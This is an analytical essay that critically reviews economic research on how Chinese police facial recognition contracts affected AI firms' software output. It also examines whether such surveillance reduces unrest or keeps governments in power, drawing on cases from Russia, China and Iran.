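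The economists also try to separate the direct benefit of data from what firms learn by handling it. Firms released more software for storing and moving data after data-rich contracts, which suggests that they learned. But the estimate for commercial software barely changes when they control for how much of this storage software each firm had made before its contract, so they conclude that the data or the algorithms mattered directly. That is reasonable if a firm's earlier storage software predicts well how much it stood to learn, but a firm that had never handled large datasets might have had the most to learn.

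### How much this added to the industry

If each of the 387 firms with a data-rich contract released 1.9 extra commercial products, together they released about 720 extra. The averages in the main table imply that the industry's firms released at least 46,700 commercial products, not counting what government contractors released after their first contract. The extra data therefore accounts for at most 1.5% of the industry's commercial products. If police contracts also caused all of the less certain 5.8, the combined gain would be about 6,100 products, or roughly 12% of a total that includes them.

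The count ignores quality, so police data could have mattered more for the best firms than these percentages suggest. It could also have mattered less, because a winner's new product for shops may replace one that a rival would have sold. Beraja and colleagues acknowledge that giving data to selected firms could discourage others from entering the market and slow the industry's growth.

The estimates cover only Chinese firms, so they can't show whether authoritarian states have an advantage in facial recognition. The economists leave that question open, but Harvard Magazine reported the research as finding that such states may have an "inherent and decisive advantage."

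### Is police data still worth as much?

The contracts in the study end in 2019, and even then the evidence that firms had no good alternative to police data was weak. Beraja and colleagues quote the founder of a leading Chinese AI firm, who said that year that government data was the biggest source of data for firms like his. They also cite Li Keqiang's figure of 80%, but that is the government's share of all data in China, most of which has nothing to do with faces.

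In their model, the benefit of police data shrinks as private data becomes a better substitute, and it can disappear. Public collections of face photos have grown. Microsoft released about 10 million photos of roughly 100,000 people in 2016, then withdrew them in 2019. In 2021, researchers at Tsinghua University and elsewhere published 260 million photos of 4 million people. These collections are mostly pictures of well-known people from the web, which are good for training software to match one clear portrait to another, as a phone or a passport gate does. They are less useful for training software to follow a stranger from one street camera to the next, because they contain few blurred faces seen from above and few sequences of the same person walking past.

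Computer-generated faces could fill some of that gap. A developer can generate images of the same invented person from any angle and in any light, and already knows which images match. But the program that generates them is usually trained on real faces, and it may not reproduce all the flaws in footage from a cheap camera on a wet night. Private video is a closer substitute, and firms that sell cameras to shops and offices may be able to collect a lot of it if their customers and the law allow.

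Police data has therefore probably lost much of its value for matching portraits but kept more of its value for tracking people through video. Bombardini suggests testing the prediction that firms with plenty of data already gain less from a data-rich contract. Beraja and colleagues divided firms by productivity and found similar gains in both halves, but they did not divide them by how much data they already had. Running this test on contracts since 2019 could show whether the advantage from police data has faded.

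## Do contracts that follow unrest make firms more innovative?

Contracts that follow unrest are a better test than most of whether police contracts make firms grow, because a firm cannot easily time its expansion to a protest in a distant city. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja and colleagues found that firms released about 10.7 more software products in the two years after a first police contract of this kind, and roughly half of the extra products were for private customers. It is less clear that the firms grew because their customer was the police, and the unrest itself seems to have made little difference.

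### How a contract comes to count as politically motivated

The economists count unrest with the Global Database of Events, Language, and Tone (GDELT), which uses software to extract events from news articles around the world. They found 9,267 unrest events in China between 2014 and 2020, excluding national and international ones. When several outlets cover the same event, GDELT records it once.

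These events include protests (such as demonstrations and hunger strikes), demands (such as for aid or a change of leader) and threats (such as a threat to boycott). Going by the averages that Beraja and colleagues report, only a quarter of the events were protests, while 45% were threats. However, their average of 2.4 events across 8,167 prefecture-quarters (one prefecture over three months) implies about 19,800 events, more than twice the total of 9,267, and the article does not explain the difference.

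A police contract counts as politically motivated if the prefecture that issued it had above-median unrest in the previous quarter. The economists call this a proxy because they cannot observe why the police bought anything. If a newspaper reports in March that residents are threatening a boycott, a contract the police sign in May for a railway station system could count as politically motivated, even if they had been planning the system for a year. One reported threat may be enough, because a few prefectures account for so much of the unrest that the median prefecture probably had no recorded events in a typical quarter.

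The study covers only each firm's first government contract, because a firm that does a good job for one city may be more likely to win work in the next, so its growth could be the cause of a later contract instead of the result. But the average winner received about 26 contracts over the whole period, and a firm could win several of them within two years of its first. The estimates therefore measure the effect of becoming a government supplier, which is probably larger than the effect of a single contract.

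### What censorship could hide

The state controls China's media, so GDELT, a database built from news reports, could miss a lot of unrest. Beraja and colleagues cite research finding that the authorities have generally not censored reports of local unrest. Some scholars argue that the central government benefits from such reports because they reveal problems that local officials would like to hide. Beraja and colleagues also compared GDELT's event counts with those from other sources, such as Radio Free Asia, a US-funded broadcaster, and found very similar levels.

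The sources have similar totals but may have recorded unrest in different places or quarters. The economists also cite Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts, who found that Chinese censors allow criticism of the government but silence collective expression.

If a police force keeps protests out of the news, its prefecture will look calm and its contracts will count as neutral. Such mistakes, if random, would make politically motivated and neutral contracts look more alike than they are. But they are probably not random, because reporters cluster in big cities. "Above-median unrest" may therefore partly mean above-median news coverage. Still, big cities do not seem to drive the results. When the economists account separately for contracts from Beijing and Shanghai, the increase is 12.5 products instead of 10.7.

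They also find similar patterns for protests, demands and threats, which censors presumably treat differently. They report this check for police purchases and later unrest, but not for firms' software.

### What happened after the contract

The table gives the estimated increase in a firm's software output eight quarters after its first politically motivated contract. The second column labels contracts using unrest predicted from the weather, which makes a booming local economy less likely to explain both the unrest and the software. The standard errors in brackets show how uncertain each estimate is. By convention, an estimate at least about twice its standard error is statistically significant.

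| Extra products after eight quarters | Observed unrest | Unrest predicted from weather |
|---|---|---|
| All software | 10.7 (3.7) | 9.3 (2.1) |
| Government | 3.5 (1.5) | 3.1 (0.9) |
| Commercial | 5.1 (2.4) | 3.7 (1.1) |

The rest is general software with no clear customer. Beraja and colleagues estimate the total increase at 48.6%. Firms had released an average of 22 products before their first contract. The 95% confidence interval for commercial software runs from about 0.4 to 9.8 products, so the true effect could be close to zero or about twice the estimate.

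The result also depends heavily on the last quarter. With observed unrest, the increase in total output is not significant in any of the first seven quarters after the contract. The economists write that firms produce significantly more software within a year, which holds when they control for firm size and contract value (7.2 products, standard error 3.3) but not in their main version (5.6, standard error 4.0).

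The article also reports that output did not differ between future winners and other firms before the contract, but its appendix shows an exception. In the last quarter before the contract, future winners gained about 1.3 products on other firms, a statistically significant difference. They may have been finishing software for their bids, or their growth may have begun before the contract could affect it. In earlier quarters, future winners were if anything growing more slowly, so there is no sign that the police chose firms that were already growing fast.

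Over a longer period, firms shifted towards government work. Four and a half years after the contract, they had released 10.7 extra government products and 7.9 extra commercial ones. Police contracts may therefore help commercial work at first and later draw firms into supplying the state.

### Police contracts compared with other government contracts

Any government contract might help a firm by bringing in money and useful contacts, especially if officials are anxious after a protest and choose their suppliers carefully. Beraja and colleagues therefore compare police contracts with contracts from other public bodies, such as schools, hospitals and banks, in places that had just experienced similar unrest. They estimate:

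y_it = Σ_T β1_T × T_it + Σ_T β2_T × T_it × PublicSecurity_i + α_t + γ_i + δ_t X_i + ε_it

y_it is the firm's total software output, and T_it, α_t, γ_i and ε_it mean the same as in the equation for data-rich contracts, but with quarters instead of half-years. PublicSecurity_i is 1 if the firm's first contract came from the police and 0 if it came from another agency. The term δ_t X_i lets firms with different characteristics grow at different rates. The β1 coefficients measure the rise in output after a non-police contract, and the β2 coefficients measure the extra rise after a police contract.

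The next table shows the extra rise after eight quarters. The versions with controls account for the contract's value and an index of the firm's size before the contract.

| Extra products after a police contract | Observed unrest | Observed unrest, with controls | Predicted unrest | Predicted unrest, with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All software | 9.8 (3.4) | 4.0 (3.8) | 7.5 (1.9) | 4.1 (1.7) |
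| Government | 2.2 (1.3) | −0.1 (1.5) | 2.4 (0.8) | 1.5 (0.9) |
| Commercial | 5.5 (2.2) | 2.0 (1.6) | 3.2 (1.0) | 1.6 (0.6) |

Without controls, firms that won police contracts increased their commercial software output by an estimated 5.5 products more than firms that won other government contracts, whose output hardly rose. With controls and observed unrest, this difference falls to 1.98 products (standard error 1.62) and is not significant. With controls and predicted unrest, it falls to 1.55 but remains significant. The difference in government software is not significant in either version with controls.

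Beraja and colleagues argue that these controls may remove too much. A large contract can help a firm innovate by bringing in a lot of money, so comparing only contracts of equal value hides part of the contract's effect. This objection is fair for contract value but not for the firm's earlier size, which the contract cannot have changed. Because the index combines the two, the published tables don't show which one matters. Before publication, Beraja and colleagues controlled for firms' capital and contract value separately and reported results similar to their main ones.

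The simpler comparison also counts against their argument. If the controls removed an important part of the effect, they should also shrink the estimates in the first table, but adding them there raises the estimated increase in commercial software from 5.1 products to 5.3.

Even if the argument is right, a school that spent as much could have the same effect. The effect that remains after the controls, between one and a half and two commercial products, is a better estimate of what is distinctive about working for the police. It is close to the 1.9 extra products that firms released after data-rich contracts in the 2022 study, although that study compared police contracts with more and less data. The economists also find that firms released more tools for storing and managing data after police contracts than after non-police ones, which fits the idea that police data explains the difference.

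The size of the comparison group is unclear too. The article's text gives 6,557 non-police contracts, but the averages in its summary table imply about 18,700. The economists' data are public, but nobody seems to have published an independent reanalysis, which could settle the count and show whether size or contract value explains the fall.

### Does it matter that the contract followed unrest?

To see what difference unrest makes, Beraja and colleagues compare police contracts issued after unrest with police contracts issued in calmer times. Comparing police contracts with school contracts after a protest shows only the effect of contracting with the police rather than with schools.

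Beraja and colleagues tested whether politically motivated contracts crowd out commercial work, since police worried about unrest might make unusual demands on a firm's engineers. They found no sign of this. Commercial output rose at least as much after these contracts as after neutral ones, and perhaps slightly more towards the end of the two years. In the 2021 version, they also reported that firms did not release more surveillance-oriented commercial software after politically motivated contracts, so the extra products were probably not just police tools repackaged for landlords and employers.

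This weakens the claim in *AI-tocracy* that political repression directly spurs innovation. If a contract after a protest helps a firm about as much as a contract in a quiet year, fear of unrest can help the industry only by leading the police to buy more.

### Firms that won nothing

The industry as a whole might gain nothing from these contracts if the winners simply take engineers and customers from other firms. Beraja and colleagues therefore examine firms that never won a government contract. The table shows how these firms' output changed over the eight quarters after unrest in their home prefecture, or after another firm won a politically motivated contract.

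| Firms without contracts | All software | Government | Commercial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters where unrest occurred | 24.0 (10.1) | 1.4 (1.1) | 9.8 (4.7) |
| Headquarters in the same prefecture as a winner | 0.00 (0.07) | 0.03 (0.03) | 0.05 (0.05) |
| Same parent company as a winner | −0.5 (0.4) | −0.1 (0.4) | 1.4 (0.3) |

The economists conclude that the contracts did not detectably harm other firms and may have helped them, so the industry as a whole could have benefited more than the firms that won the contracts.

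The figure of 24 products is too large to support this. It is more than twice the 10.7 extra products that contract winners released, even though the firms behind the figure of 24 won nothing. Most winners of police contracts also come from other places, so there is no obvious way for a local protest to help a nearby software firm through procurement. If knowledge were spreading from winners to their neighbours, firms in the same prefecture as a winner should have released more products, but their output did not change.

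A more plausible explanation is that unrest and software growth share a local cause. A fast-growing city attracts new firms and also has more disputes over pay, housing and land. Beraja and colleagues raise this concern about their main result and use the weather to address it there, but they don't do the same for the spillover estimates. They also mention that local governments may change other policies after unrest, which could help or hurt nearby firms.

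A local boom is less likely to explain the winners' own growth. The increase is still 10.8 products when the economists leave out contracts from a firm's home prefecture, and the same when they leave out its whole home province.

Sister companies released 1.4 more commercial products, but their total output did not rise, which implies that they released fewer general products. They may have shifted towards commercial work.

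None of these tests covers a rival in another city, although facial recognition firms compete nationally. Suppose a contract winner takes business from such a rival, which leads the winner to release five more products and the rival five fewer. The industry's total output has not changed, but comparing the two firms gives an effect of ten products. Harm to rivals could therefore make the contracts look more useful than they are. The economists say their three tests are not exhaustive.

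The harm could also extend beyond the industry. Noam Yuchtman, one of the economists, warned in an interview for *China's AI-Tocracy Quells Protests and Boosts AI Innovation* (Laursen, 2023) that an economy focused on tools of repression may neglect other technologies it needs, and that innovative people may leave autocracies and foreign investors may avoid them. Comparisons between Chinese facial recognition firms cannot reveal these losses, because the losses affect every firm in the sample or fall on firms outside it.

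### Do the winners sell abroad?

Beraja and colleagues use exports as a sign that a firm's products can compete internationally. They found 176 export deals among the 7,837 firms they studied, drawing on press releases, news reports and the bibliography of a report on AI surveillance by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank. Among firms whose first contract followed unrest, those that worked for the police were 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points more likely to start exporting than those that worked for other agencies. The economists describe this as a tripling.

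This result is based on very few firms. Only 1% of firms with a politically motivated contract exported anything between 2014 and 2021. Since 1,095 firms won contracts in total, that 1% is at most about 11 firms.

The 1% is also hard to reconcile with the size of the effect. If only 1% of the firms in a group ever export, that group can't be 3.2 percentage points ahead of another. The likely explanation is that the economists give more weight to firms with more subsidiaries, so a few large corporate groups could account for most of the increase.

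The sources are also more likely to cover police suppliers than other firms. The Carnegie bibliography focuses on foreign governments that buy AI surveillance technology, so it would include a firm that sells street cameras to Laos but could easily miss one that sells checkout software to a supermarket in Thailand. The economists' own search of company news may have filled some of these gaps. The export result is therefore reasonable evidence that some police suppliers found police customers abroad, but weak evidence that police contracts made firms better at AI in general.

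### What a count of software shows about quality

Most of these results depend on counting registered software products. Most of those products are micro-inventions, which are small improvements to something that already exists. Macro-inventions are radically new ideas, like the deep neural networks that made modern facial recognition possible. Small improvements can add up to a lot, but a count doesn't show whether they did. Firms with more software have higher market values, but that doesn't show it either, because large firms tend to have both more products and higher values.

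Beraja and colleagues make two other checks on quality:

- **Major releases.** The estimates hardly change when the economists count only new products and full version upgrades. This rules out a flood of minor updates, although it is the firm that decides whether to call an update version 2.0 or 1.3.
- **Video.** They look separately at facial recognition in video, which they consider the most difficult and advanced part of the field, and describe the results as qualitatively similar.

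The video check is the most informative, and its results are weaker than that description suggests. Footage from street cameras should help video products most, so if police data were improving the best commercial software, the effect should be clearest here. When the analysis uses observed unrest, firms released 1.2 more video products after eight quarters (standard error 0.8), and only 0.3 of these were commercial. With predicted unrest, the total is 1.0 and statistically significant, but the commercial part is again 0.3 and not significant.

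The split between commercial and government products also depends on the model that sorts them. The economists retrained this model with three other settings. The estimated increase in commercial software stayed between 5.1 and 6.2 products, but its standard error roughly doubled. The increase was no longer significant under any of the three settings with observed unrest, and it stayed significant at the 5% level under only one with predicted unrest. The estimated increase in total software doesn't depend on how the model sorts customers.

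Firms may also register more software without writing more. A company that starts selling to the government might register tools it already used in-house, because the buyer wants official paperwork. This could explain some of the growth after a first contract. It is less likely to explain the gap between police and non-police contracts, since the buyers in both cases are public bodies.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology already measures quality directly by testing how accurately companies' algorithms match faces. Beraja and colleagues cite its 2020 ranking, in which Chinese firms held the top four places, to show that China is among the leaders in the field. They do not check whether a firm's accuracy improved after it won a police contract. That comparison, which is possible for firms that entered the tests more than once, would show whether police work led to better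 facial recognition or only to more products.

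## Does facial recognition reduce unrest and keep governments in power?

Chinese police forces buy more facial recognition after local unrest, and conditions that usually encourage unrest then seem to have less effect. Beraja and colleagues found both results in data from 2013 to 2020, although the second is less certain. There is much less evidence that facial recognition also makes a government harder to remove.

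### Do the police buy AI because of unrest?

The economists relate police purchases in each prefecture to unrest there in the previous quarter:

AI_i,t+1 = β Unrest_it + α_t + γ_i + δ_t X_i + ε_it

Unrest_it is the number of unrest events in prefecture i in quarter t, and AI_i,t+1 is the number of facial recognition contracts its police sign in the next quarter. The one-quarter lag allows for the time it takes to issue a contract. The other terms work as in the equations for software, except that prefectures replace firms and X_i contains characteristics such as local income and population.

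After unrest rises by one standard deviation, police purchases rise by 0.20 standard deviations (standard error 0.04). This means 18 or 19 extra events lead to about 0.7 extra contracts, compared with an average of 1.7 per prefecture each quarter. The conversion is approximate because Beraja and colleagues describe the outcome as contracts per person in one passage and as the number of contracts in another. The police also buy about 5,500 more cameras.

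Purchases were only slightly higher in the quarters before unrest. They jumped in the quarter after it, and then the effect faded. The police were therefore probably reacting to unrest rather than preparing for it.

Local unrest still explains only a small part of the market. If every event has the same effect, the average of 2.4 events a quarter accounts for about 0.09 contracts, or 5% of police purchases. Political motives overall could account for much more, since officials may fear future protests or follow national orders to prevent them. The equation cannot measure the effect of a national order, because α_t removes whatever affects every prefecture at once.

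### How the weather instrument works

A booming city may have more disputes and also a richer police force, which would produce the same pattern even if the police ignored unrest. Beraja and colleagues therefore isolate the part of unrest that they can predict from the weather:

1. They collect 18 daily measures, such as rain, thunder and visibility, from the weather station nearest to each of 344 prefectures.
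2. They combine these measures with each other and with whether unrest occurred anywhere else in China that day. The weather cannot affect a protest that nobody wants to hold, so it should matter mostly on days when people are protesting somewhere.
3. A statistical procedure called LASSO keeps the combinations that best predict local unrest and discards the rest. This gives the economists less freedom to pick whichever ones suit their argument.
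4. They add up the predicted events for each quarter and estimate how police purchases respond to them.

The predictor that LASSO selected most often was thunder on a day with unrest elsewhere, which was associated with more local unrest. The economists suggest that severe weather can cause hardship, expose a poor government response, or make it harder to deploy the police. Storms are unlikely to have affected purchases directly, for instance by leading a "smart city" office, which the economists count with the police, to buy an emergency management system. Storm damage should not depend on whether people are protesting in another city, so a direct effect should also appear when weather is considered alone, but in one of the economists' checks, weather alone did not predict purchases.

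With the instrument, a rise of one standard deviation in unrest leads to 0.377 standard deviations more police AI (standard error 0.084), almost double the simple estimate of 0.20. The figure is this high largely by chance. The procedure splits the data into ten parts at random, based on a starting number called a seed. Beraja and colleagues used seed 1 for their main result, then tried the first 100 seeds and disclosed that seed 1's estimate was at the 87th percentile. The median was 0.241. Using the median would remove about three quarters of the gap between the two methods, so the weather results support the simple estimate but give little reason to double it.

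### Does police AI weaken later unrest?

Cities station more fire engines where fires are common, so a map of engines and fires would make the engines look harmful. It would be better to ask whether a dry, windy week leads to fewer fires where there are more engines. Police AI raises the same problem, because the police buy it where unrest is high and unrest in one quarter tends to continue into the next. Beraja and colleagues therefore ask whether weather that favours unrest has less effect where the police already own more AI:

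Unrest_it = β1 Stock_i,t−1 + β2 Weather_it + β3 (Weather_it × Stock_i,t−1) + α_t + γ_i + δ_t X_i + ε_it

Stock_i,t−1 is all the AI that the prefecture's police had bought by the previous quarter. Weather_it is the number of unrest events predicted from the weather. β2 is the effect of the weather where the police have an average amount of AI, and β3 is how much that effect changes when they have one standard deviation more AI.

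The table gives the results for police AI and for three other kinds of stock, with standard errors in brackets. All four versions control for local income.

| Stock | Effect of weather on unrest (β2) | Change per standard deviation of stock (β3) | Change in percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police AI | 0.918 (0.161) | −0.227 (0.115) | −25% |
| Police AI multiplied by cameras | 0.911 (0.159) | −0.569 (0.228) | −62% |
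| Police cameras alone | 0.918 (0.154) | 0.057 (0.079) | +6% |
| AI bought by other public bodies | 0.938 (0.168) | −0.044 (0.030) | −5% |

Weather one standard deviation more favourable to unrest than usual leads to roughly 17 extra events where police have an average amount of AI, and roughly 13 where they have one standard deviation more AI than average. The claim that AI cuts the effect of weather by a quarter is based on this difference. The estimate is significant only at the 10% level, and its 95% confidence interval runs from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. Adding controls for population makes it significant at the 5% level.

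Cutting the weather's effect on unrest by 25% reduces unrest itself by much less than 25%. In average weather, one standard deviation more police AI is associated with 0.15 fewer events per quarter, about 6% of the average. Favourable and unfavourable weather cancel out over time, so the same figure applies across all quarters. With all the controls, even this small difference disappears. The police buy more AI where unrest is getting worse, so these estimates probably understate its effect, and the study has no reliable estimate of how much police AI reduced unrest overall.

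### What else could explain the result?

The number of contracts grows over time, so high levels of police AI occur mostly in later years. If the link between weather and unrest weakened over those years for some other reason, police AI would appear to have weakened it. But camera stocks and other public bodies' AI also grew over time, and neither is associated with a weaker link.

Well-run local governments might both buy technology and handle complaints better. The result for other public bodies is some evidence against this explanation, but it is not decisive. The two estimates for AI differ by 0.18, and if they are independent, the standard error of that difference is about 0.12. Police AI may therefore have no larger effect than AI in schools and hospitals. More convincingly, Beraja and colleagues find that neither past unrest nor the career incentives of local leaders changes the effect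 of the weather.

In average weather, places with one standard deviation more of the combined stock of AI and cameras had about 4.6 more unrest events, a statistically significant difference. This is probably because police buy both technologies where they have the most trouble. The combined stock is associated with less unrest only when the weather is at least 0.43 standard deviations more favourable to unrest than usual. The equation includes only the product of the two stocks, not each stock separately, so the estimate is weak evidence that AI and cameras work better together than apart.

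Police AI cuts the effect of weather on protests by about a third, and the estimate is significant at the 5% level in most versions of the analysis. For demands, such as calls for aid, the estimate is close to zero in the first version and never significant. This difference fits the idea that facial recognition is responsible, since cameras can identify people in a street but not people who sign a petition.

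The near-zero result for demands also weakens the economists' argument that censorship probably doesn't explain the results, because that argument relies on the results looking similar for every kind of unrest. Police with advanced surveillance may be good at keeping protests out of the news, in which case the data would show less unrest when only the reporting had changed. Some protests may also have moved to a neighbouring prefecture, which would make the technology look more effective than it is.

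### Fewer police officers

Police forces also hired fewer people after buying AI. An increase of one standard deviation in police AI contracts was associated with a decrease of 0.072 standard deviations in hiring the following year, or about six fewer officers, compared with an average of 59 hires. This result is also significant only at the 10% level. The share of new hires in desk jobs rose by about five percentage points, which is significant at the 5% level.

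Beraja and colleagues conclude that AI replaces patrol officers but still requires staff to analyse its output. Alternatively, police forces that struggle to recruit may buy AI to fill the gap. Either way, hiring does not explain the result for unrest, which hardly changes when the economists control for it.

### Do fewer protests make a government safer?

The Communist Party governed China throughout the study, so the data contain no case of a government losing power.

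Most Chinese protests do not threaten the Party. Homeowners led 36% of the protests recorded between April and June 2026 in *China Dissent Monitor 2026* (2026), a count by Freedom House, a US organisation that tracks political rights. Workers led 24% and rural residents 18%. Homeowners were often in dispute with the companies that manage their buildings. Police who stop such a protest spare local officials some embarrassment, but they may also hide a problem that the central government would want to fix.

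Suppressing dissent could even make a government less safe. *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) describes an old dilemma for autocrats, who want to know what people think but also want them to keep quiet. The more a ruler suppresses dissent, the harder it is to see a crisis coming. East Germany and Tunisia both looked stable until small protests grew into large ones.

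Research on other kinds of surveillance gives some idea of what facial recognition might do. Xu (2021), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, compared Chinese counties before and after they installed an earlier generation of digital surveillance systems. Local governments then spent more on public security and arrested more political activists, but provided fewer public goods. Xu argues that rulers who can't identify their opponents have to keep everyone content, but once they can, they can arrest those opponents and spend less on everyone else. This suggests that surveillance changes how governments keep control, but it doesn't show whether they stay in power longer.

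In *The Digital Dictators*, Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright (2020) studied 91 dictatorships that had lasted more than a year. Between 2000 and 2017, 37 of them collapsed, and the survivors had used significantly more digital repression on average. But digital repression in their data includes internet shutdowns and online censorship, and police forces did not widely use facial recognition for most of the period. Rich governments with capable police can also afford more technology, and they would probably last longer even without it.

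China's history suggests that human surveillance matters more than facial recognition. In *The Sentinel State*, Pei (2024) argues that the Chinese Communist Party relies mainly on a large organisation of police, officials and informants, with technology as a supplement. He estimates that roughly 1% of the population, or more than ten million people, are informants. The Party also survived for decades before facial recognition existed.

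Informants complicate the results on unrest too. If police forces that buy a lot of AI also run good informant networks, the informants, rather than the AI, may keep people at home when conditions favour a protest. The economists control for police hiring, but this doesn't account for informants, who do not appear in recruitment records.

### What do recent protest counts show?

Protests have continued as surveillance has spread. Tibetan Review reports that Freedom House's monitor recorded more than 5,000 cases in 2025. It also reports that an analysis for Sky News found 48% more cases in the first eleven months of 2025 than in the same period of 2024. The news database used in *AI-tocracy* contains about 1,300 events a year. The monitor and the database cover different years and define events differently, but the gap suggests that news reports miss many wage and housing disputes.

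The counts then fell. Freedom House recorded 846 protests in the second quarter of 2026, 45% fewer than a year earlier. *中國「異見」遍地開花！* (吳, 2026), a report for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, gives 948 for the third quarter, a fall of 33%.

The fall in recorded protests, from about 1,540 a year earlier to 846, is not good evidence that surveillance reduced unrest, because censorship could explain it. In February 2026, China's internet regulator ordered social media platforms to remove or hide posts that "incite negative feelings". Freedom House estimates that protest posts on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, then fell by half. If the monitor could see only half as many protests as before, 846 recorded protests would correspond to about 1,700 under the old conditions, slightly more than a year earlier. This calculation is rough because Douyin is one of several sources.

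Censorship also skews which protests the monitor records. Freedom House found that two thirds of 2,970 Douyin posts about protests in the second half of 2025 had disappeared. Deletion rates were among the highest for posts showing the authorities detaining protesters or using violence against them. The monitor may therefore be most likely to miss protests where the police respond most forcefully.

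Protest counts show that surveillance has not made protest impossible, but even perfect counts would not show whether facial recognition reduces unrest. Protests rose in 2025 while the economy was slowing and many firms could not pay their workers, and they might have risen more without the cameras.

### Can AI predict who will protest?

A more ambitious use of AI would be to find opponents before they act. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that this cannot work reliably on a whole population. Such a system estimates how risky each person is, and the police investigate anyone above a set threshold. A low threshold catches more real opponents but also more innocent people, who may turn against the government because of how they are treated. Raising the threshold to avoid this means missing more opponents.

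Real threats are so rare that even a very accurate system produces mostly false alarms. Suppose ten people in a city of one million are real threats, and the system correctly flags 99% of them and correctly clears 99% of everyone else. It would flag about ten real threats and about 10,000 people who are not threats.

- It flags 0.99 × 10, or about ten, real threats.
- It also flags 0.01 × 999,990, or about 10,000, innocent people.

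Only about one flagged person in a thousand is a real threat. For even half of the alarms to be correct, the system could flag no more than one in every 100,000 innocent people.

False alarms are a serious problem if the police arrest everyone the system flags, but less serious if they use the system to decide where to look. Narrowing a million people down to 10,000 makes the search a hundred times smaller. If an officer needs ten minutes to check each name, ten officers could check them all in about a month. If the system produced 10,000 new names every day, keeping up would take more than 200 officers. How much false alarms matter therefore depends on how often the police run the search, how many staff they have, and how much they care about avoiding wrongful arrests.

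Anastasopoulos and Lian give two more reasons why better software would not solve the problem. People who know what the system looks for change their behaviour, for instance by using coded language or leaving their phones at home. Local officials also distort the data, and may leave out incidents to look stable or exaggerate them to look vigilant.

Eddie Yang, a political scientist, tested a related problem with 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network. Models trained on such posts learn only from what people dare to write in public, so they are poor at recognising what people might write in a crisis. As Farrell recounts, Yang scored the posts with a Chinese social media company's own model for detecting politically sensitive content. Adding more censored posts to the training data barely improved the models' accuracy, but adding posts from Chinese speakers on Twitter, where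 the Chinese government could not censor them, improved it significantly.

Yang's result applies to software that analyzes what people write. It applies less to facial recognition, because fear changes what people say much more than it changes their faces. Someone who wears a mask hides from the system but doesn't give it false data about other people.

### Why identification does not need prediction

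Police can identify people in a photograph of a protest without predicting anything. Everyone in the crowd is of interest to them, so the problem of rare events does not arise. The software can still match two different people by mistake. If it does so once in a million comparisons, a search through 10 million stored faces would return about ten wrong candidates along with the right one. An officer could probably rule out most of the ten by checking their age, home address or phone location.

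Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI can confirm who someone is when the police already have a suspect. They regard this as a different task from picking out risky people among millions. Their argument is therefore a good reply to claims about predicting rebellion, but it does not weaken most of the case for facial recognition as a tool of control.

The Insider's *AI in an iron grip* describes how two governments have used facial recognition to identify protesters. In Belarus, the security services searched old video of the 2020 and 2021 protest marches, and people went to prison years after taking part. In Turkey, the authorities compared street footage with social media profiles after protests over the arrest of Istanbul's mayor, and detained about 2,000 protesters and journalists. It is unclear how many of them the police could have found with ordinary detective work.

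People may stay away from a protest because they fear that a camera might identify them and they would lose their jobs, even if the police actually identify few protesters. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose inmates never know when a guard is watching. They argue that the fear fades once people see the system fail. But news that people have gone to prison years after a march could make the threat more credible.

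Facial recognition helps police identify protesters, but it doesn't increase the number of people a government can punish. A city that can prosecute 2,000 people can punish everyone in a crowd of 1,000, but only one person in 500 in a crowd of a million. If people know this, facial recognition should be much better at preventing small protests than at stopping large ones. Evidence from Moscow, China and Iran is consistent with this, although three cases cannot prove it.

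### Moscow: a man on his own

In 2019, the Moscow subway's surveillance system identified Nikolay Glukhin, an activist who had demonstrated alone. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that he took his case to the European Court of Human Rights. In 2023 the court ruled that mass facial recognition without strict legal safeguards violates the right to privacy. By then Russia no longer recognised the court's authority, so the ruling probably did little to restrain the police.

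Russian police have also used a facial recognition system called Sfera to identify people who joined earlier anti-government protests and arrest them before planned ones, according to research described in Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*. This prevents protests without the police having to predict who might become an opponent, because they already have a list of past protesters.

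A government does not need complete coverage to find activists with facial recognition. The Insider reports that only about 7% of Russia's 15 million cameras, or about a million, were connected to AI in May 2026. A few thousand such cameras in one city's subway stations may be enough to find most of the city's known activists.

### China: protests in many cities

China's vast camera network did not prevent protests from breaking out in several cities at once in November 2022. People held up blank sheets of paper to oppose the government's strict pandemic controls, and some made political demands. On 7 December the government announced its biggest relaxation of the rules since the pandemic began, while police detained or pressured some protesters.

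Anastasopoulos and Lian see this as an example of "threshold whiplash", in which a government controls people too tightly, provokes a backlash and suddenly relaxes its controls. That is a plausible account of the pandemic rules, but the economy was also suffering and the rules were expensive to enforce, so the protests may only have hastened a change that was coming anyway. It also explains little about facial recognition. The government conceded on the policy but still pursued individual protesters, and being able to identify people is useful to a government that wants to do both.

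An episode earlier that year shows how effective a list of names can be without facial recognition. Customers of several rural banks in Henan province could not get their money back and planned to protest. Local officials reportedly used a phone-based system for controlling infections to turn the customers' health codes red, which barred them from travelling. This kept some of the customers away, but it also showed people across the country that the system could serve political ends, which added to the anger behind the protests in November.

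### Iran: protests across the country

Iran's government responded to the protests that began in 2022 by installing AI cameras to detect women breaking the headscarf law. The Insider says the system checks faces against the national biometric passport database and can issue fines, block bank accounts and send court summonses without involving the police. Automatic fines partly overcome the limits of prison space, because a government can fine far more people than it can jail.

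Even so, many women continued to defy the law, according to Anastasopoulos and Lian. In January 2026, millions of people in all 31 provinces joined the largest protests since the 1979 revolution, despite the cameras. The government survived those protests by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

Iran is the clearest evidence that facial recognition alone cannot protect a government from a mass uprising. When the uprising threatened the government, its survival depended on whether armed men would obey orders to shoot. The cameras may still have prevented smaller protests beforehand or helped the police find people afterwards.

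## Did demand for facial recognition speed up AI in general?

Demand for facial recognition probably didn't speed up AI in general by much. Police demand may have helped Chinese firms reach the top of facial recognition, although firms elsewhere have since caught up. Some skilled people from those Chinese firms went on to work on China's leading language models, which are trained on text and used in chatbots, but the money and data for these models came from elsewhere.

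### What a study of one field leaves out

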